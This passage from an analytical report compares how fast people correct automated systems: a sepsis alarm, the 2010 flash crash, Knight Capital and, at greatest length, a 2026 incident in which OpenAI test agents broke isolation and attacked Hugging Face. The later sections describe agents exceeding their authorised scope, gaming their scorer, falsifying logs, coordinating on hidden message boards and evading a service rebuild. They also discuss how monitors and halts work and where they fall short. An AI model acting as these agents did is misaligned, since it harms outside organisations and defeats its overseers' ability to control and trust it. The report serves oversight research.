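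The sepsis alarm turned off during the pandemic had already been performing poorly. An evaluation at one large academic centre, cited in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, found that it missed two thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Later research, reported in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), suggests a reason. When given only data from before a patient's first treatments or tests, the model was no more accurate than a coin toss. Much of its apparent skill seems to have come from shortcut features that are particularly unhelpful for an early warning, namely signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics.

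### Replacing the alarm

Epic, the company behind the model, began developing a new version in February 2021 and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The first version gave each piece of patient data a fixed weight. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the new version learns from each hospital's own past patients and uses the international definition of sepsis.

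*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) provides a better-controlled comparison of the two versions, covering 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version raised the alerts while the old one only calculated scores in the background. Both scored the same patients at the same time, so a change in the patients can't explain a difference between the versions.

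The new version was better at every health system. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, it rated the first as higher risk 82% to 92% of the time, compared with 65% to 84% for the old version. False alarms were still common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, up from 7% to 14% with the old version.

The results could be biased in favour of the new version because the study identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, which an alert may prompt a doctor to place. The recorded rate of sepsis didn't change noticeably when the new version came in, which suggests that this effect was small. The study was not designed to test whether better alerts save lives.

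Training on local data fits the alarm to a hospital's usual patients, but those data can't include a disease that nobody has had yet. To catch 60% of cases, one health system needed a threshold score of 14 and another needed 37, so the right setting depends heavily on who the patients are. If a new epidemic changed a hospital's patients within three weeks, its threshold might again suit patients it no longer had. The study didn't test this, since its data begin in August 2023, after the worst of the pandemic.

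Hospitals also have to adopt a new version before it can help. As of August 2025, three years after its release, 95 healthcare organisations used the new version to predict sepsis, and more than 100 still used the original.

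## Incidents in which software acted faster than people could stop it

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo took about 55 minutes to suspend its service after requests from its cars surged. Trading software can lose hundreds of millions of dollars in less time. Two US market failures, in 2010 and 2012, are well documented because exchanges time-stamp every trade and regulators later examined the records. Both cases provide good evidence about how long correction takes, though not about learned objectives, because programmers had written the trading rules by hand.

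### Five seconds in the flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, with share prices already falling, a fund manager's program began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Each minute, it was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

That rule works if high volume means that many people want to buy. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass those contracts back and forth among themselves and volume rises to 30,000, the program sells 2,700, although no new buyers have arrived. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the main times:

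- *2.32 p.m.:* The program starts. It sells about 35,000 contracts in the next 13 minutes.
- *2.45 p.m. and 28 seconds:* An automatic safeguard at the exchange pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eases, buyers return and the price starts to recover.
- *2.51 p.m.:* The program stops, having gone on selling while prices rose.

In the 2010 flash crash, share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, according to the official report quoted by TraderPlanet. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few moments earlier. The Dow Jones index lost nearly 1,000 points before closing down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

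Traders could see prices falling, but nobody had to work out why before the pause took effect. The safeguard reacted to market conditions, so the first effective warning came at the same time as the stop. Regulators published their explanation on 30 September, nearly five months later, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The pause interrupted the trading around the selling program long enough for buyers to return, but it did not change the program or its rule.

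A single recovery can't prove that the pause caused it, since buyers might have returned anyway. The pause also covered only the E-Mini, so it did not protect the connected market in individual shares, where trading began to break down at about the same moment. In June 2010 regulators approved a rule for individual shares that applied across all US markets. If a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it would stop for five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

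FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that an official advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. That seems right, because five seconds lets other software recalculate its prices, but drivers taking over a car needed about 10 to 30 seconds to understand a much simpler situation.

### The repair that made things worse

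Knight Capital was a large US stockbroker. In late July 2012 its technicians installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, but missed the eighth, which still contained an old, unused function. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out what followed on 1 August in an order of October 2013:

- *8.01 a.m.:* Knight's system begins sending staff automated emails that mention the error. It sends 97 before the market opens. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
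- *9.30 a.m.:* The market opens. New orders activate the old function on the eighth server, which keeps buying and selling without registering that it has already filled the orders.
- *During the next 45 minutes:* Staff look for the cause while the system continues to trade. They remove the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers start running the old function too.
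- *About 10.15 a.m.:* The faulty trading ends. Knight has made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and loses over $460 million.

Knight lost roughly $10 million for each minute of trading. It had almost an hour and a half from the first email until the market opened, which was plenty of time to fix one server if somebody had read the message.

Knight removed the newest code, which was the wrong fix because the broken server was the one that had missed the update. Removing new code is a reasonable first guess when a system breaks just after an update, but an emergency repair depends on a correct diagnosis. Switching off all eight servers would have worked whether or not the new code was at fault, because stopping a system usually doesn't require knowing what is wrong with it. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures telling staff how to respond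 to such an incident, and relied mainly on its technology team to find and fix the problem while trading continued.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent has to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting one specified security flaw. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other.

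This timeline combines OpenAI's technical report with the company's summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message for other agents, during training | |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team noticed this and some of the messages |
| 26–27 June | Took control of an internal software service | A security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
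| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | After another alert, staff rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board and regained internet access | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face shut the agents out |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the intrusion |
| 19 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | A further security alert led to an investigation |
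| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion and stopped the tests |

By the time the tests stopped, agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories and some other private data. OpenAI says its own customers' data were not affected.

This incident was slow compared with Knight's 45 minutes. The agents moved quickly once inside Hugging Face, going from one machine to administrator-level control of several systems in under 13 hours. But 23 days passed between the alert on 27 June and the stop on 20 July. The alert came about a day after the agents took control of the internal service. The people who investigated it traced the activity to ExploitGym while there was still time to intervene, but decided to let the run continue.

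OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know about the message board or why it mattered, although another team had seen signs of it in May. The leaders repaired the service and restarted the tests. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the first new agents in its records started at about 9 p.m. on 7 July, and some were exchanging messages again by 5 p.m. the next day. The rebuild had removed one way for the agents to communicate, but they still tended to look for another.

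METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research. They counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Many of those agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, the day before Hugging Face locked out the rest. METR doesn't know why, though it suspects an outside process ended them. Because nobody can explain this halt, it should be treated as luck rather than as a successful correction.

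An organisation that an agent has attacked also needs time to respond, and it can't start until it learns of the attack. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, but the Australian government had to be told. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age's "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (November 2026). For about three months, the government could not check what the agent had accessed or warn anyone. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

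### What the agents were after

METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They didn't rely on this method because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked. Early reports, such as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* in July, had said that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers.

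METR had AI models sort the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the attack when it was busiest. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or earlier records were the main motive for about 30. The two motives often overlapped, and METR didn't check these labels closely.

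The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so they could have submitted it on the first evening and passed, and their days of work on the attack could not have improved their scores.

Most of the activity came from tasks that may have no solution. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet those tasks made up 93% of the ones discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved:

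$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47.$$

This fits the simulated pressure tests, in which agents broke rules most clearly when they had no permitted way to succeed. But agents also joined the board more often when they had a larger reasoning budget, so this doesn't separate the effect of having no solution from the effect of working longer.

### Misunderstood instructions or a different objective?

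Some evidence suggests that the agents misunderstood what they were allowed to do. OpenAI had trained its models to work together when given a tool for doing so, and the requests on the message board looked much like instructions. One agent hesitated because its user hadn't authorised harm to outside systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission.

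The original instructions clearly limited agents to the specified flaw. METR examined between 10 and 30 transcripts at a time and found strong evidence that agents often knew they were exceeding the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no agent that concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. A few agents refused to take part, which also suggests that agents could understand the limits.

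A better explanation for most of the behaviour is that the agents were pursuing a pass from the scorer, a proxy goal for solving the task. On a solvable task, an agent with either goal has a reason to find and use the flaw. The goals lead to different behaviour on an impossible task, where an agent with the intended goal should report that the task can't be done, while an agent that wants a pass has a reason to deceive the scorer. OpenAI found that some cheating had earned rewards in training, and that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Højmark and colleagues saw a related trend in o3, which sided more with its grader later in training.

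Some agents ruined their own chances of passing so that others could learn something about the scorer, so the desire to pass doesn't explain everything the agents did. One agent still had most of its budget left when others urged it to end its run early for an experiment, and it agreed. It had already decided that its attempt was probably worthless, so it may have given up little. Still, METR found many agents sharing discoveries that didn't help them at all, and some wrote that they wanted to help their "peers". OpenAI concludes that agents adopted goals from one another.

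Alternatively, the model may have had no settled objective beyond finishing its task, and paid too little attention to limits. OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent. In a test after the incident, giving models the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product reduced attacks on outside systems by a factor of more than 100. Since this change had such a large effect, the model probably wasn't determined to attack in all circumstances. But reward-seeking could also explain the result, because a model trying to get a high score from its grader might take stricter instructions as a sign that the grader penalises such attacks. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a test in which the instructions conflict with what the grader rewards.

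In this report's terms, cheating that earned rewards in training is goal misspecification. Extending that cheating to a three-day attack on another company looks more like goal misgeneralization. Capability failure is the least convincing label for the attack itself, although the agents' mistake about the scorer helped cause it.

### Pauses, monitors and a 35-second halt

In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Training now takes place offline, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet,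 according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

These pauses gave engineers time to repair the models' training environments, but they depend on the company's own judgement. In its safety framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at the highest risk level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but the framework is voluntary, as Fortune (2026) noted.

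OpenAI also uses other models to monitor its agents. Small classifiers check a model's internal activity each time it produces a word or word fragment. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning and refer serious cases to people, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. This monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

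OpenAI says Control Room, its central system for stopping jobs, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each time a job requests more output from a model, the system checks whether the job still has permission to run. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), most of the delay comes from stored copies of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove that delay.

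The measures affect different parts of the correction time:

| Step | In the Hugging Face incident | New measure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | One team saw signs in May, and a security tool raised an alert on 27 June | Monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding a concern |
| Decide | Staff let the test continue after the June alert | For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the job unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes |
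| Act, and have the action take effect | OpenAI stopped the tests after the alert of 19 July | A job's output ends within 35 seconds of the order |
| Correct the objective | Rebuilding the service left it unchanged | New training, with no comparable time limit |

If the first three steps each take as long as the targets allow, the total is 60 minutes and 35 seconds, and the halt accounts for only 1% of it. An hour would have been short enough for Hugging Face, where the agents needed most of a day to spread through its systems, but too long for Knight Capital, which lost $460 million in 45 minutes.

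The most useful change may be the new rule that uncertainty leads to a pause. In June, staff who were unsure could leave the test running. Monitors can also pause a job directly, as 凤凰网 reports, which would reduce the delay to the time needed to detect the problem plus 35 seconds. That is closer to the exchange's safeguard of 2010. Pausing when in doubt suits research because an unnecessary pause wastes only time and computing power. Control Room stops all output if it breaks down, which would be a poor default for software controlling cars in traffic.

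OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company had already used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence that they would catch other kinds. Monitoring of this type existed before July but didn't cover these tests. An alert also achieves little if people respond as they did on 27 June.

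Another weakness of monitors that read a model's reasoning is that written reasoning isn't always an accurate account of the model's motives, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, citing research by Anthropic and others. The agents in this incident put great effort into disguising their recorded actions from the scorer, but METR found that they took little interest in disguising their reasoning. Agents that are more secretive about their reasoning may be harder for monitors to catch.

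Stopping a job doesn't remove what it has left behind. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found access keys and code that earlier agents had stored, and used them to regain control of the internal service. A halt within 35 seconds would have ended the earlier agents' output but left those files in place. Stopping a job also doesn't change what the next agent will try, so OpenAI is adding training that rewards models for recognising an impossible task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This gives agents an acceptable alternative to completing the task, which they lacked in ExploitGym, but the company has not yet shown that the training works in situations unlike those it covers.

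### What the incident reports may omit

OpenAI ran the tests, held the records and wrote the most detailed account of what went wrong. Its technical report concentrates on the security failures and the models' behaviour. It leaves OpenAI's handling of early warnings, including the 27 June decision that allowed everything afterwards, to a separate review.

METR's investigation is an important check, but OpenAI set its limits. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the first messages in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the stop on 20 July. The investigators couldn't query the main model, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. METR says that any removal important to its conclusions is noted. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits for the analysis. It also acknowledges that it made some drafting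 choices partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators.

The agreed scope also excluded whether the behaviour came from particular training runs and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reported that METR itself had listed both among the questions an independent investigation should answer. The evidence that training rewarded this kind of cheating therefore comes only from OpenAI.

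The records may be unreliable as well. METR found that agents had falsified some of their own recorded actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The cases it found were small and obvious tests, but better falsifications would be harder to find. OpenAI, by contrast, says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two statements may concern different logs, but the published accounts don't make this clear.

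METR also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the transcripts, because reading them all by hand would have taken far too long. METR found that the model often accepted the agents' point of view uncritically, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious. OpenAI's monitors may have a similar weakness if they belong to the same model family as the agents they watch.

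Reports by outside regulators can be incomplete too. The official 2010 report on the flash crash didn't mention Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. Five years later, US authorities accused him of contributing to the crash by placing large orders he never meant to execute.
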